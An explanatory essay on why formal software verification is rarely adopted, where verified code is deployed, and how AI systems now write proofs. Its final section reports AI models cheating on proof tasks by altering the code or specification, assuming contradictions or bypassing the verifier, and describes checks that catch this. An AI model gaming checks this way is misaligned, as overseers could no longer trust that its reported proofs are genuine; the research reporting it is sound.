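Later figures are harder to interpret. Trustworthy Systems reports that the proof files had grown to around 500,000 lines by 2015, two and a half times their size in 2009, but the growth includes both proofs of new properties and repairs to old proofs.

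Some proofs survive code changes much better. *Formal Methods at Scale*, by Dodds, Launchbury and Magill, describes proofs that the verification company Galois wrote for cryptographic code at Amazon Web Services (AWS). The proofs run again automatically whenever a programmer changes the code, and with careful initial design they often pass without repair. Dodds and his co-authors consider this necessary for adoption in production. Cryptographic routines are an easy case, though, because the algorithm stays the same while programmers tune the code. Product teams change what the software does, so they have to change the specification too.

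### Does verified code run slower?

In the 1970s, researchers at UCLA who tried to verify a version of Unix had to simplify it so much that the kernel ran about ten times slower. The seL4 team set out to show that verification no longer required such a loss of speed.

The seL4 team measured how many processor cycles the kernel needs to deliver a short message. This is the critical number for a microkernel because nearly everything on the machine depends on messages. A comparable unverified kernel with hand-written assembly code took 206 cycles on the same board. seL4 took 224 before the team verified its fast route for messages. Verification exposed a few rare errors, and the checks added to fix them raised the figure to 259. Further work reduced it to 227, while the team's best unverified version took 188.

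The verified kernel was therefore about a fifth slower than the best version its developers could write. They saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the remaining optimisations, only diminishing returns. A gap of this size would not matter for most products.

Response time was a more serious problem for devices that must react to an interrupt, such as a signal from a sensor, within a guaranteed time. The guaranteed limit for seL4 was 481 microseconds, although the longest delay the team observed was 95. They calculated that they could have reduced it to about 60 if they had not needed to verify the kernel, compared with 41 for QNX, a commercial real-time system. To do this, they would have had to let interrupts break into long operations at more points, when data structures are half-updated and the usual invariants are temporarily false. Most of the extra invariants would have been hard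 to prove and taken a lot of work, so the team accepted the slower response.

### Scarce experts and missing specifications

Writing these proofs takes specialist training. Kleppmann's "wild guess" is that a few hundred people in the world can do it. Universities may not be training many more. *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) says that many universities are cutting courses in formal methods, the wider family of mathematical techniques that includes formal verification, probably because the courses seem too difficult.

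But they also report that companies were moving many engineers with this expertise to other work, especially artificial intelligence. If a shortage of experts were the main obstacle, employers would be unlikely to reassign the ones they had. Some of the shortage must come from weak demand, since few students will learn a difficult skill that few employers want.

A team with an expert still needs a specification. Wayne, in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods*, counts finding the right one among the biggest challenges in the field and the objections people raise most often. For seL4, the abstract specification was a small part of the job. It took 4 person-months, because the team was designing a small kernel of a well-understood kind and could decide exactly what each call should do. But at a company with a ten-year-old billing system, nobody may have written down what the system should do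 in every case, and the requirements may change before anyone finishes the specification.

The customer also has to understand the specification. Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* is an essay by Mike Dodds, who learned about this problem on sales calls. A client may receive a theorem a thousand lines long, hear that the system is verified, and then call three months later about a serious bug that the theorem never covered. For AWS's cryptographic library, LibCrypto, Galois listed 30 or 40 caveats that explain what the proofs mean. Within a company, engineers tend to simplify such caveats, the chief technology officer hears only the results, and the publicity department announces that there are no bugs.

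### Late benefits and cheaper alternatives

Dodds reports that most of his sales calls ended without a project, partly because clients would have to pay a lot before receiving much. In a typical proof project, the team first writes definitions, then proves lemmas, and reaches the main theorem only near the end. When a client asked what a modest budget would buy, the answer was often just some definitions. Dodds would suggest four times the time and eight times the money, and the client usually didn't call back.

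By contrast, a few tests find a few bugs on the first day, and more tests will probably find more. A team that releases every two weeks can stop testing whenever the money runs out and still keep the benefits of the testing it has done.

It is also hard to estimate how much work a proof will take. Galois proved two versions of its theorems about AWS's library, one for fixed key sizes and one for keys of any size. The two looked almost the same, but the second took nearly as much work as the first. A few awkward lines of code often take most of the work, and nobody can tell beforehand which ones.

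Verification is more expensive for teams that already have code. The seL4 developers designed their kernel to suit the proof. It uses a single processor, keeps interrupts mostly switched off and is written in a subset of C. A team with a large product that wasn't designed this way would have to rewrite parts of it, perhaps in a language with better proof tools. Dodds points out that such a rewrite can make the team harder to staff, which is a real problem for most organisations.

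Even a client with money to spend on quality usually has better options. Code review, automated tests and fuzzing are much cheaper, and many projects don't do enough of them. Dodds admits he finds it hard to tell a client with no test suite that a proof is the best use of their budget. Galois's work for AWS came after years of auditing and analysis of the same code. Using the cheaper methods first makes sense, but it limits the market for proofs to a few critical components at very rich and very cautious organisations.

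A client who pays for a proof still has to pay for testing. Inc. Russia reports that Antithesis, which sells testing, spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more flaws by running its own tests.

Consultants have adjusted their pitch accordingly. In a guide to making the business case for formal methods, Wayne leaves out proofs about code because checking a design is "a much easier sell". Checking a design can reveal a mistake before anyone has built the system. Computer Things' *How to convince engineers that formal methods is cool* recommends showing sceptical colleagues a bug in their own system, either a current one or an old one that the method would have caught. This has to overcome the objections that formal methods are too academic to be practical and too hard.

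### Who pays for the bugs?

Dodds claims that "no one cares about correctness". He means that developers care about bugs only up to a point and have already accounted for the rest. This was true even of some companies that make aircraft or vehicles.

His example is a manufacturer of high-assurance systems whose leaders believed their product was already more reliable than its competitors. They didn't win or lose sales on reliability, so improving it further was worth nothing to them. They did care about compliance testing, which the company had to complete before it could sell the product. Their engineers had to write enormous numbers of tests by hand, which delayed releases and made the work hard to staff. The company would gladly have paid for a tool that made compliance cheaper, whether or not the tool made the product more correct.

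Kleppmann's explanation is that, for most systems, the expected cost of the bugs is lower than the cost of the proof that would remove them. This may be partly because bugs are a negative externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. If an app loses a customer's data, for example, the customer suffers most of the harm.

Let L be the expected loss to everyone from the bugs that a proof would prevent, c the cost of the proof, and s the fraction of the loss that falls on the developer. The developer gains from the proof only if sL > c, but society gains whenever L > c. The seL4 team forecast that repeating their proof would take 6 person-years, or about $830,000 at the labour cost implied by their figures. Suppose, for illustration, that the bugs in a component of that size would cost $5 million in total and that the developer would bear a tenth of this. The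 proof would save the developer $500,000, which is less than it cost, but society would gain about $4.2 million.

In that case, a law that made developers liable for more of the damage would change the decision. But if L is smaller than c, the proof is a waste of money no matter who pays for the damage, and the only remedy is a cheaper proof. Kleppmann thinks verification was too expensive for most software even if developers had had to pay for all the damage. Two participants in Garavel's survey were more concerned with who pays. One wrote that companies "get away with the consequences of their bad development", and the other blamed governments for not imposing proper penalties.

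### What surveys of practitioners found

Garavel and colleagues invited 170 prominent experts in formal methods to complete an online questionnaire in June 2020 and received 130 replies. Three respondents had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. They asked the experts what limits the adoption of formal methods in industry, and each expert could choose up to 12 of 18 answers, including "other".

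| Limiting factor | Share of experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Engineers lack proper training | 71.5% |
| Academic tools have limitations and lack professional maintenance | 66.9% |
| Poor integration into the industrial design process | 66.9% |
| Steep learning curve | 63.8% |
| Developers are reluctant to change how they work | 62.3% |
| Managers are not aware of formal methods | 57.7% |
| Companies pay too little attention to quality and security | 56.2% |
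| Too costly, with no perceived immediate added value | 26.9% |
| Too slow for time-to-market constraints | 17.7% |
| Other approaches to quality work better | 13.1% |

On this evidence, habit and training matter much more than cost. But only 15.4% of the same experts said that formal methods pay off immediately. Another 58.5% expected a profit in the medium and long terms, and 12.3% only in the long term. This agrees with Dodds's account of why clients walk away, because a benefit that arrives in three years is worth little to a team that has to justify its budget this year.

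The panelists had devoted their careers to these methods. They know the technology very well, but they are poorly placed to say why others turned it down. They also have an obvious reason to blame engineers' lack of training rather than admit that their product isn't worth the cost. Even so, two-thirds of them also blamed the tools that academics produce.

Gleirscher and Marmsoler surveyed a wider group for *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (2018, revised 2020). They advertised an online questionnaire on mailing lists, LinkedIn groups and similar channels between August 2017 and March 2019, and received 216 responses. Half of the respondents had used formal methods in practice as engineers or consultants, and 72% had used them in an academic setting.

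In every industrial role, more respondents intended to use formal methods than had used them before, which Gleirscher and Marmsoler interpret as a sign that people find the methods useful. Respondents didn't find them easy to use, and the main challenges included scalability, skills and education. Their main motive was private interest, and pressure from regulators was a minor one. This helps to explain the behavior of Dodds's manufacturer, which spent heavily on whatever compliance required. If regulators seldom ask for proofs, the companies that spend most on assurance have little reason to buy them.

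These results probably overstate enthusiasm in the industry. The researchers estimate that only 1 to 2% of the people they reached responded, and people interested in the subject were more likely to do so. Respondents can also say they intend to use a method and then never use it. The complaints look more reliable because they have hardly changed. Gleirscher and Marmsoler found their results strongly consistent with a survey that Austin and Parkin published in 1993. Garavel and colleagues cite a study of 31 people in aerospace in which the top barriers were education, tools and the industrial environment.

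Both surveys covered formal methods in general, including model checking and other techniques much cheaper than a full proof of correctness. Cost would probably have ranked higher if the surveys had covered only full proofs.

### Was it a rational choice?

In Dodds's experience, engineers are "mostly rational" about the costs and benefits of formal methods, and he rejects the theory that they avoid them out of ignorance or conservatism. He says most of the projects he proposed weren't worth the price to the client. He sells these projects, so this admission deserves some weight.

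But the people on his sales calls had already heard of formal methods and were interested enough to talk to Galois. Ignorance can't explain why they declined, but it may explain why thousands of other teams never called, so the experts in Garavel's survey may be right about those teams.

The two explanations also overlap. A steep learning curve is a matter of both training and cost, because months of training are expensive, and a manager who declines to pay for them may be right that they aren't worth the money. The rational view would be weaker if teams also neglected methods that are cheap and clearly useful. Dodds himself provides an example, since many projects barely test or review their code. It is hard to believe that all of them considered a test suite and found it too expensive.

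For full proofs of correctness, though, the better explanation is that teams made a rational choice not to use them. The seL4 team had world-class experts, a small program designed for verification and a precise specification, yet the proof still took several times as much effort as the code. Training and better habits would not have made the proof much less work for an ordinary business application, though they would have done more to spread lighter methods. Skipping a proof can also be rational for the developer even when users bear the resulting losses.

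### Using a component that someone else verified

Nearly all of these obstacles apply to teams that verify their own code. A team can instead adopt a verified kernel, compiler or cryptographic library and leave the proof to the developers of that software. The code that Galois verified for AWS protects the traffic of hundreds of millions of people, who did not need to understand verification to benefit from it. Sharing verified software also spreads its cost. At $362 per line, seL4 cost about $3.1 million, and if a hundred products shared that cost, each would account for $31,000.

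The surveys contain little evidence about this second kind of reluctance, because they asked about using the methods and not about using the software they produce. Some of the reasons are visible in the components themselves. For example, seL4's confidentiality theorem holds only if the system switches off all interrupts except the timer, so device drivers have to keep checking whether their devices need attention. The proof also assumes that devices cannot write directly to memory, although this is a standard way to speed up data transfer. A team with an existing product may have to redesign it to meet these conditions or use the kernel without the confidentiality guarantee.

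Adopters must also judge what has been verified. Dodds has not read seL4's formal model in detail and guesses that most of its users haven't either, so they rely on the phrase "formally verified". The Cryspen dispute showed that relying on that phrase can be a mistake. Adopters may also have to wait for new versions. Inc. Russia reports that Apple's engineers are conservative about updating their verified cryptographic library because the audits take so long. Slow updates matter less for a component that implements a fixed standard than for one whose users want new features every month.

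## Where has verified software been deployed, and why there?

Most of the verified software in everyday use is cryptography. Anyone who opens a secure website in Chrome or Firefox runs some of it, and the browser makers got it from researchers who had already done the proofs. Other well-documented cases are Amazon's access-control engine Cedar, the network code in Microsoft's cloud, and control software for trains and aircraft.

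### Browsers, Linux and Python

Curve25519 is a widely used method for two computers to agree on a secret key. It needs a lot of arithmetic on 255-bit numbers, and only the remainder after division by the prime 2²⁵⁵ − 19 matters. Ordinary processor arithmetic handles at most 64 bits at a time, so programmers split each number into pieces and keep track of the carries between them. They also avoid division, which is slow, by replacing a + 2²⁵⁵ × b with the much smaller a + 19 × b. Both have the same remainder because 2²⁵⁵ has remainder 19.

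The best way to split the numbers depends on the prime and the processor, so experts used to rewrite the code by hand for each combination. Fiat Cryptography, a tool from MIT, automates this. Its developers wrote general algorithms and proved them correct once. Given a prime and a type of processor, the tool generates specialised code and a proof that the code is correct.

Google added the generated code to BoringSSL, the cryptographic library that Chrome uses. In 2019 MIT News reported the researchers' estimate that about 90% of Chrome's secure communications ran the code. In later slides titled *Fiat Cryptography*, the developers put the figure at "probably over 95%" of browsers' secure connections. These figures include any connection that uses the code at some point, and most of the other code involved in such a connection is unverified.

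The other main source is HACL*, a library from Project Everest. Microsoft Research started Everest in 2016, with the French institute INRIA and Carnegie Mellon University, to build verified replacements for the software behind secure websites. Mozilla (2017) put HACL*'s Curve25519 code into a test version of Firefox and believed it was the first major browser maker to have verified cryptography. In *Project Everest*, a retrospective from June 2026, Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues count around 17 HACL* algorithms in Firefox's security library. That library now also includes code from libcrux, the subject of the Cryspen dispute.

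The HACL* developers write their code and proofs in F*, a language designed for the purpose, and a compiler translates the code into C. They worked hard to make this C look handwritten, down to the comments and parentheses, so Mozilla's engineers could review it like any other code and maintain it if the researchers moved on. The engineers could also copy a handful of files for each algorithm they wanted instead of taking the whole library.

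Speed mattered as much as convenience. Ahman and colleagues write that without speed, many conversations with potential users "would simply have been non-starters". Crypto ID's *Performance improvements via formally verified cryptography in Firefox*, a repost of a Mozilla article, reports that Fiat's code made Curve25519 nearly 10 times faster on 32-bit machines. But the comparison is with Firefox's previous code, so the figure may mostly reflect how slow that code was.

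A better example of a proof helping speed is one that made a risky-looking optimisation acceptable. The optimisation relies on instructions that Intel added to let a processor track two chains of carries at once. In 2017 researchers used them to speed up Curve25519. Mozilla and the developers of WireGuard, a program for private network connections, were interested in the faster code until testing revealed several bugs in it. The Everest team then used the same instructions to write and verify its own version, which was faster than every other known implementation, verified or not.

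WireGuard's developer, Jason Donenfeld, used Everest's Curve25519 code in the Linux kernel. The kernel's code for 32-bit machines came from Fiat Cryptography, but according to a comment in the source, it was "tweaked" after the tool generated it. The proof covers only the code as generated, so users have to trust the edits.

Python's developers turned to HACL* after a security flaw was found in code that Python used. Mouha's *CVE-2022-37454* describes the flaw, a buffer overflow in the official code for SHA-3, a standard method for computing a short fingerprint of a file or message. SHA-3's designers had written the code, and the flaw went unnoticed for over a decade.

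The HACL* developers had to change both the library's code and its proofs before Python could use it. They had not fully modelled what happens when a computer runs out of memory, so they added this case and made the code report the error. HACL* also checks many of its preconditions at run time, in case an unverified caller breaks them.

CPython, the standard version of Python, uses HACL*'s code for authenticating messages only when the unverified OpenSSL version is missing or disabled. In October 2025 CPython's maintainers updated this code to fix a memory leak. HACL* has been proved memory-safe, which means it doesn't access memory it shouldn't, but a memory-safe program can still fail to free memory it no longer needs.

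### Apple and Microsoft prove their own code

Companies with large cryptographic libraries often prefer to verify the code they already have. *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody*, by researchers at Galois and Amazon Web Services, describes proofs for an encryption routine and a hash function in Amazon's library, both written in a mix of C and assembly. Apple and Microsoft have since taken verification further with code for the new post-quantum standards.

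In May 2026 Apple published its proofs for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which are part of corecrypto, a library on more than 2.5 billion active devices. Apple wanted to avoid a repeat of the early years of elliptic-curve cryptography, when deployed code had subtle, exploitable bugs. Its engineers link the code to the standards in four steps:

1. They rewrite the C code by hand as a model in Cryptol, a language for describing cryptographic algorithms. A tool called SAW proves that the model matches the C code.
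2. A translator that Galois built for Apple converts the model into Isabelle.
3. The engineers translate the official standard into Isabelle by hand and prove that the model is equivalent to it. This takes more than 50,000 proof steps.
4. For routines that Apple rewrote in assembly for speed, they prove that each is equivalent to the C routine it replaces.

Two of these steps involve translation by hand. SAW will fail to match the Cryptol model to the code if an engineer makes a mistake in the model, but if an engineer misreads the standard, the proof may succeed for the wrong algorithm, so people have to check that translation carefully. Apple also assumes that the C compiler is correct. SAW could not cover every message length for ML-DSA, so Apple relied on conventional tests there.

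Microsoft is gradually rewriting SymCrypt, the library that provides the cryptography in Windows, from C to Rust, partly because Rust makes proofs easier. Proving things about C code often requires showing that two pointers don't refer to overlapping memory. As Microsoft explains, Rust's type system already guarantees this for references that can change data. The tool Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean, where Microsoft proves that it matches the standard.

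Test builds of Windows use the verified ML-KEM and SHA-3 code, according to Microsoft's July 2026 post *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) also covers ML-DSA and several other algorithms, but that code is experimental and not part of SymCrypt. AI agents wrote the proof steps for ML-KEM, which take 25,389 lines, or about 11 for each of the 2,349 lines of Rust code. The core of the ML-KEM specification takes 308 lines.

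The proofs revealed a bug in SHA-3's output routine, which lets callers request output in several instalments. If a caller had already taken 3 bytes and then requested 13 more, the routine should have written the 5 bytes left in the current 8-byte word, followed by the next 8 bytes. Instead, it wrote those 8 bytes at the start of the buffer, over the first 5, and left the last 5 positions unwritten. The agent could not complete the proof for this case and drafted a bug report with a one-line fix.

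Another bug was in the Rust code for FrodoKEM, an alternative to ML-KEM. A function combines all the differences between two lists into one 16-bit number d, which is 0 only if the lists are equal. It then subtracts 1, shifts the result right by 8 bits and keeps the lowest 8 bits. The result should be 255 for equal lists and 0 otherwise. But if d is 65,535, subtracting 1 gives 65,534, and shifting that by 8 bits gives 255, so two different lists count as equal. The shift should have been 16 bits. The bug was dangerous because this comparison protects against tampered messages.

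Neither bug is strong evidence that proofs can find bugs that tests can't. Microsoft's developers found the SHA-3 bug independently by comparing the outputs of different implementations, and one unit test with two very different lists would have exposed the other bug. The ML-DSA bug that Apple found is a better example because it occurred only in the rare cases when a value left its expected range.

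Ho and colleagues measured the verified SHA-3 at 8% faster than Microsoft's old C code, and ML-KEM at 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast for its two main operations. An experimental version of SHA-2 was about 40% slower. Most of these differences come from how well each version uses the processor's vector instructions. The proofs helped a little by showing that some steps in ML-KEM were unnecessary, so the team removed them.

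### Cedar: a proved model and tested code

Cedar is an open-source language, developed by Amazon Web Services, for writing rules about who may do what in an application, such as "editors of a list may read it". An application sends each request to Cedar's engine, which allows the request if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. Wrongly allowing a request could expose private data.

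The Cedar engine that customers run is written in Rust, and nobody has proved it correct. Instead, the team wrote a second version in Lean, called the model, and proved properties of it (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024, *How We Built Cedar*). In 2024 the model had 1,673 lines, compared with 15,693 lines of Rust. It leaves out optimisations, detailed error messages and the parser that reads the text of the rules.

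The team proved, for example, that a request is always denied if any "forbid" rule applies, and that the order of the rules doesn't matter. The hardest proof was about the validator, which checks rules for type errors before anyone uses them. If the validator accepts a rule, it can never cause a type error on a request of the expected form. The work on the validator exposed four bugs, including one that made the validator run forever on certain inputs.

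To connect the model to the Rust code, the team uses differential testing:

1. A generator invents a schema, which lists the kinds of users, objects and actions in an imaginary application.
2. It then creates data that fit the schema, and rules and requests that refer to those data. Without this coordination, most rules would mention things that don't exist, and the tests would mainly exercise error handling.
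3. The Lean model and the Rust code both process the same input.
4. If their answers differ, at least one of them is wrong, and a developer investigates.

In one case the Rust code accepted internet addresses with numbers in octal, a base-8 notation, while the model rejected them. The model can also be at fault, and in another case it rejected the valid address "::". Each test target runs for six hours a day, long enough for most to try millions of inputs. By 2024, comparing the Rust code with the model had found 10 bugs, and random tests of properties of the Rust code alone had found another 11.

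This method gives a weaker guarantee than a proof about the Rust code. The proofs show that the model has the desired properties on every input. The tests compare the Rust code with the model only on some inputs, so the properties are established for the Rust code only on the inputs tested where the two agree. If the two disagree on one random input in a billion, 10 million tests have about a 1% chance of revealing a disagreement. If the test generator can't produce any input on which they disagree, running more tests won't reveal the problem.

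Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that their tests missed. One was in the Rust code for `in`, the operation that checks whether a user belongs to a group, which an access-control engine must get right. The random inputs never triggered it. The tests also missed the bug that made the validator run forever, which was found only by attempting a proof. They missed the parser bugs because those arose from malformed text, and the test generator produced only well-formed rules.

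The team considered two ways to get the stronger guarantee. The first was to ship the Lean version, which was fast enough, with a median time in tests of 6 microseconds compared with 10 for the Rust version. But few programmers know Lean, it lacks many useful libraries, and engineers would have had to debug C code generated by the Lean compiler. The second was to verify the Rust code directly, but in 2024 the team judged that the tools weren't ready.

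The tools that Cedar's developers rejected included Aeneas, which Microsoft now uses for SymCrypt. Cryptographic code mostly does arithmetic on arrays of numbers. Aeneas may not suit Cedar even today, because it still doesn't support concurrency or some common ways of sharing data in Rust.

### Trains and aircraft

Railways used formally verified software long before browsers did. When Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in 1998 with driverless trains, the safety-critical part of its control software was developed using the B method, in which programmers develop a program and its proof together.

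A developer using B starts with an abstract model of the system and an invariant. In a simplified example, the model records which train is in each section of track, and the invariant is that no section contains two trains. The operation that moves a train requires the next section to be empty, and the developer proves that the operation preserves the invariant. The developer then replaces the abstract model with a more detailed one, which might use an array with one entry per section, and proves that the new model does only what the abstract model allows. After several steps like this, the model is close enough to ordinary code for a program to translate it into Ada or C.

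Railway control is a good fit for formal verification because the invariant is short and everyone agrees on it. Safety rules also encourage the method. The European standard for railway software, EN 50128, "highly recommends" formal methods at its two most demanding safety levels, though a company can choose another approved combination of techniques.

Aviation relies more on testing. Disselkoen and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator requires tests of critical software to show that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome by itself. Since 2011, however, a supplement to DO-178C, the main aviation software standard, has allowed developers to replace some tests with proofs. Such proofs could make compliance cheaper for a company like Dodds's manufacturer.

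SPARK, the verifiable subset of Ada, is the usual language for such work. Britain's air traffic control service uses a SPARK system called iFACTS to help controllers predict conflicts between aircraft. The proofs for iFACTS focused on showing that the program never fails with a run-time error, which is much easier than proving that all its predictions are right.

Developers of flight software often switch off a compiler's optimisations, which makes the program slower, so that reviewers can match the machine code to the source. The proof behind CompCert, a verified C compiler, offers another reason to trust the optimised code, and Airbus has evaluated the compiler on flight-control software for this purpose.

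### What the deployments have in common

The cryptographic projects had the advantage of starting from a precise, published standard, which most software teams lack. Microsoft's network parser project succeeded without one.

Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, runs many customers' virtual machines on the same hardware. Its network code must read the headers of messages that an attacker may have written, and a mistake could give the attacker control of the host machine. For many of these messages, the only specification was what the existing code did. The Everest researchers and Windows engineers worked out the rules by reading and testing that code, which Ahman and colleagues call "specification archaeology". The team described more than a hundred kinds of message in about 5,000 lines of a new language, 3D, and a tool generates about 30,000 lines of verified C from those descriptions.

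The product teams would accept a slowdown of at most 2%, and the new code stayed within that limit. They also needed a proof that the parser never reads the same input twice. Otherwise, an attacker who shares the memory could supply a safe length for the parser to check, then replace it with a larger one before the parser uses it. The code has been in production for five years without incident. When a format changes, engineers edit the 3D description and regenerate the C code.

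By contrast, Everest's implementation of TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, did not stay in use, even though it followed a published standard, had an obvious security purpose and was delivered as C code. Microsoft used its handshake, the part that sets up a connection, in an early version of another network protocol. But the Everest team never finished the proof of the handshake, and Microsoft replaced the code once its own TLS library supported the new standard. Ahman and colleagues conclude that large, monolithic systems take too much work to integrate and may still lack features that users need.

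| Deployment | Where the specification came from | What engineers received |
|---|---|---|
| HACL* and Fiat Cryptography | Published standards | Generated C or assembly |
| Apple's and Microsoft's libraries | Published standards | Their own C, assembly or Rust |
| Cedar | The team that designed the language | Rust tested against a proved model |
| Azure's network parsers | The behaviour of the old code | Generated C |
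| Paris Métro Line 14 | Safety requirements for the line | Generated Ada |

Verified software can be deployed without a published standard or a regulator, though a standard helps a lot. In the cryptographic cases, certification was mainly a constraint. Microsoft has to keep SymCrypt certified under FIPS, the US government's standards for cryptography, and this influenced how it packages the Rust code.

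In all these cases, failure would be serious, and the critical part is small and separate enough to replace without redesigning the rest of the system. A bug in a key exchange, a parser or a train controller can make everything that depends on it unsafe. Most adopters also got code that their engineers could read, build and debug with familiar tools. Cedar's team gave up proving the production code to keep that advantage.

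Most of these accounts come from the people who built the software, and projects that nobody adopted are less likely to be documented in detail. So the shared features are better evidence of what a successful deployment looks like than of how often a team with the same advantages would succeed.

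## Can AI systems write the proofs?

AI systems can now write proofs for many small programs, if someone supplies the specification and the system can retry failed proofs. AI agents wrote the proof steps for Microsoft's ML-KEM code, and in October 2026 a company reported that an Anthropic model had proved all 1,007 programs in a benchmark. But some published success rates are below 1%. The tasks, the number of attempts and the age of the models differ greatly between these results.

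### The generate, check and repair loop

Nearly all of these systems work by trial and error. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, describe a simple version:

1. The model receives a file that contains a specification and has gaps where the code and the proof belong.
2. It fills in the gaps.
3. A filter searches the new text for known ways of avoiding the proof, such as a command that makes the verifier accept a claim unproved.
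4. The verifier checks the completed file.
5. If the filter or the verifier rejects the file, the model receives the error messages and tries again. In most of these tests it had five attempts.

For example, a model annotating `Max` might propose the faulty invariant `1 <= i < a.Length`. Dafny would report that the loop may not preserve it, and the model could change `<` to `<=` and resubmit.

Developers have improved on this loop in several ways. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) has the model keep notes on all its earlier attempts so that it doesn't repeat mistakes. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) deals with superfluous invariants. A model may propose five invariants when four would do, and Dafny rejects the program if it can't prove the fifth. DafnyPro deletes the invariants that fail and checks whether the rest are enough, which can keep the model from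 using up its remaining attempts on an unnecessary invariant.

*LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering, 2026) tests proposed invariants before trying to prove them. It runs a Python version of the program on random inputs and checks whether any invariant is false at some point in a run. This is much quicker than working out why a proof has failed.

### Why a wrong guess does no harm by itself

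Suppose a model produces n wrong programs, and each independently has a probability q of passing the check that decides what to accept. The probability of accepting at least one is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If the check is a test suite that misses 1% of wrong programs, 100 wrong attempts give a 63% chance of accepting a bad one. With a sound proof checker, q is 0, so the probability is 0 for any n. A wrong guess then uses only computation, and developers can let a model guess as many times as their computing budget allows.

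For this to work, the checker must be sound, and the model must prove the claim it was given rather than an easier one. Models often break the second condition. In one example from Banerjee and colleagues, a model that was supposed to add only annotations also changed a line of code from `b := a+1` to `b := a`, so any proof it found would have been about a different program.

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on proofs about Rust programs and classified their failures. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, altered the code or the specification in 36% of its failed attempts. Zhao and colleagues, who built the AlgoVeri benchmark, also found models assuming a contradiction, which makes any statement provable.

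Most of these tricks are easy to detect mechanically. The tool from Banerjee and colleagues strips the annotations from the model's answer and checks that the remaining code is identical to the original. Breen and colleagues check that every original precondition and postcondition is still there, reject commands that bypass the proof, and have a second model look for subtler cheating, such as redefining a condition so that it is always true. Earlier researchers were less careful, and according to Banerjee and colleagues, cheating inflated some of the older published scores.

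### Four different tasks

Researchers use "verified code generation" and similar names for at least four tasks.

| Task | What the model receives | What it must write |
|---|---|---|
| Annotating code | Specification and code | Invariants, assertions and other hints for an automated verifier |
| Proving a theorem | A theorem in a proof assistant, stating that the code meets the specification | An explicit proof |
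| Writing verified code | Specification | Code and proof |
| Starting from plain language | A description in English | Specification, code and proof |

The later tasks require the model to write more, but they aren't always harder. A model that writes its own code can choose a program that is easy to prove correct, whereas a model that annotates someone else's code can't change it.

In the last task, the verifier can check the code only against the specification the model wrote, so the researchers need another way to tell whether that specification matches the description.

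### Annotating given code

The usual benchmark for annotation is DafnyBench, which contains 782 Dafny programs with their invariants and assertions removed. In 2024 the best model restored enough of these annotations for Dafny to verify 68% of the programs.

Bursuc and colleagues retested the benchmark with newer models in 2025 and reported that 96% of its programs were solved by at least one model. The best single model solved about 89%, according to the thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

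Banerjee and colleagues, two of whom work at Amazon Web Services, reported 86% on DafnyBench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and ten attempts per program. Much of their improvement came from the tools around the model. Eight general hints added 10 percentage points. One hint is to state that the slice of an array from its start to its length is the whole array, which the solver sometimes fails to infer. Another 3.6 points came from repairing 70 programs that didn't compile, so small differences between DafnyBench scores may reflect which copy of the benchmark people used.

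The highest score for one system is 92.7%, which Breen and colleagues at Axiomatic AI report for their company's own tool, AxDafny, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model alone scored 68.5% in one attempt, so AxDafny's loop added about 24 points, most of them in the first five rounds. Breen and colleagues report an improvement of 6.5 points over the previous best, but they compared their result with the 86%. The improvement over the 89% from the earlier retest is about 4 points.

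### Writing the program as well

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, partly by translating older benchmarks such as Verina, a set of 189 Lean problems. AI models had to write both the code and the proof, and they succeeded much more often in Dafny than in Verus or Lean.

Zhao and colleagues objected that many of these tasks are very easy, and that the tasks differ between languages, so the scores don't show which language is harder. Their own benchmark, AlgoVeri, has 77 textbook algorithms with matching specifications in all three languages.

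| Benchmark and model | Attempts | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, off-the-shelf models | Mostly 5 | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| AlgoVeri, Gemini 3 Flash | 15 rounds of repair | 40% | 25% | 8% |
| AlgoVeri, GPT-5.3 Codex | 8 rounds of repair | 43% | 12% | 12% |

The models did best in Dafny in every row. Dafny's solver finds many proof steps automatically, and its integers and data structures are close to the mathematical ones. In Verus, the models also had to handle Rust's machine integers and memory rules, and they often wrote code that Verus couldn't parse. In Lean, they had to find the proof steps themselves and sometimes cited lemmas that don't exist.

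A shortage of training examples is part of the explanation, although it affects Dafny too. Breen and colleagues found about 400 million Python files on GitHub but only 120,000 Dafny files. AlgoVeri may also put Lean at a slight disadvantage, because Zhao and colleagues wrote some of its Lean specifications in an unusual style to match those in the other languages.

The AlgoVeri scores exclude programs that met the specification if a second AI model judged that they didn't use the requested algorithm. This lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score in Dafny from 56% to 40%. Some of the excluded answers were cheats, but others were valid proofs about simpler programs. For example, when asked to implement union-find, a data structure that records which items belong to the same group, the models sometimes left out path compression, which makes later searches faster but doesn't change any answer. These programs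 still passed verification because the specification didn't cover speed.

Breen and colleagues translated 250 competition problems into Dafny specifications. AxDafny wrote verified solutions for 56% of them, including 75% of the easy problems, 52% of the medium ones and 28% of the hard ones. GPT-5.5 solved 12% in one attempt. The researchers then converted the verified solutions to Python and ran them on the competition's original tests.

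After conversion to Python, 32 of the 75 easy programs that AxDafny had verified passed their tests, as did 6 of the 52 medium ones. The others all ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. They failed partly because the conversion produces slow code, but the models also chose inefficient methods that were easier to prove correct.

### Some programs are easier to prove than others

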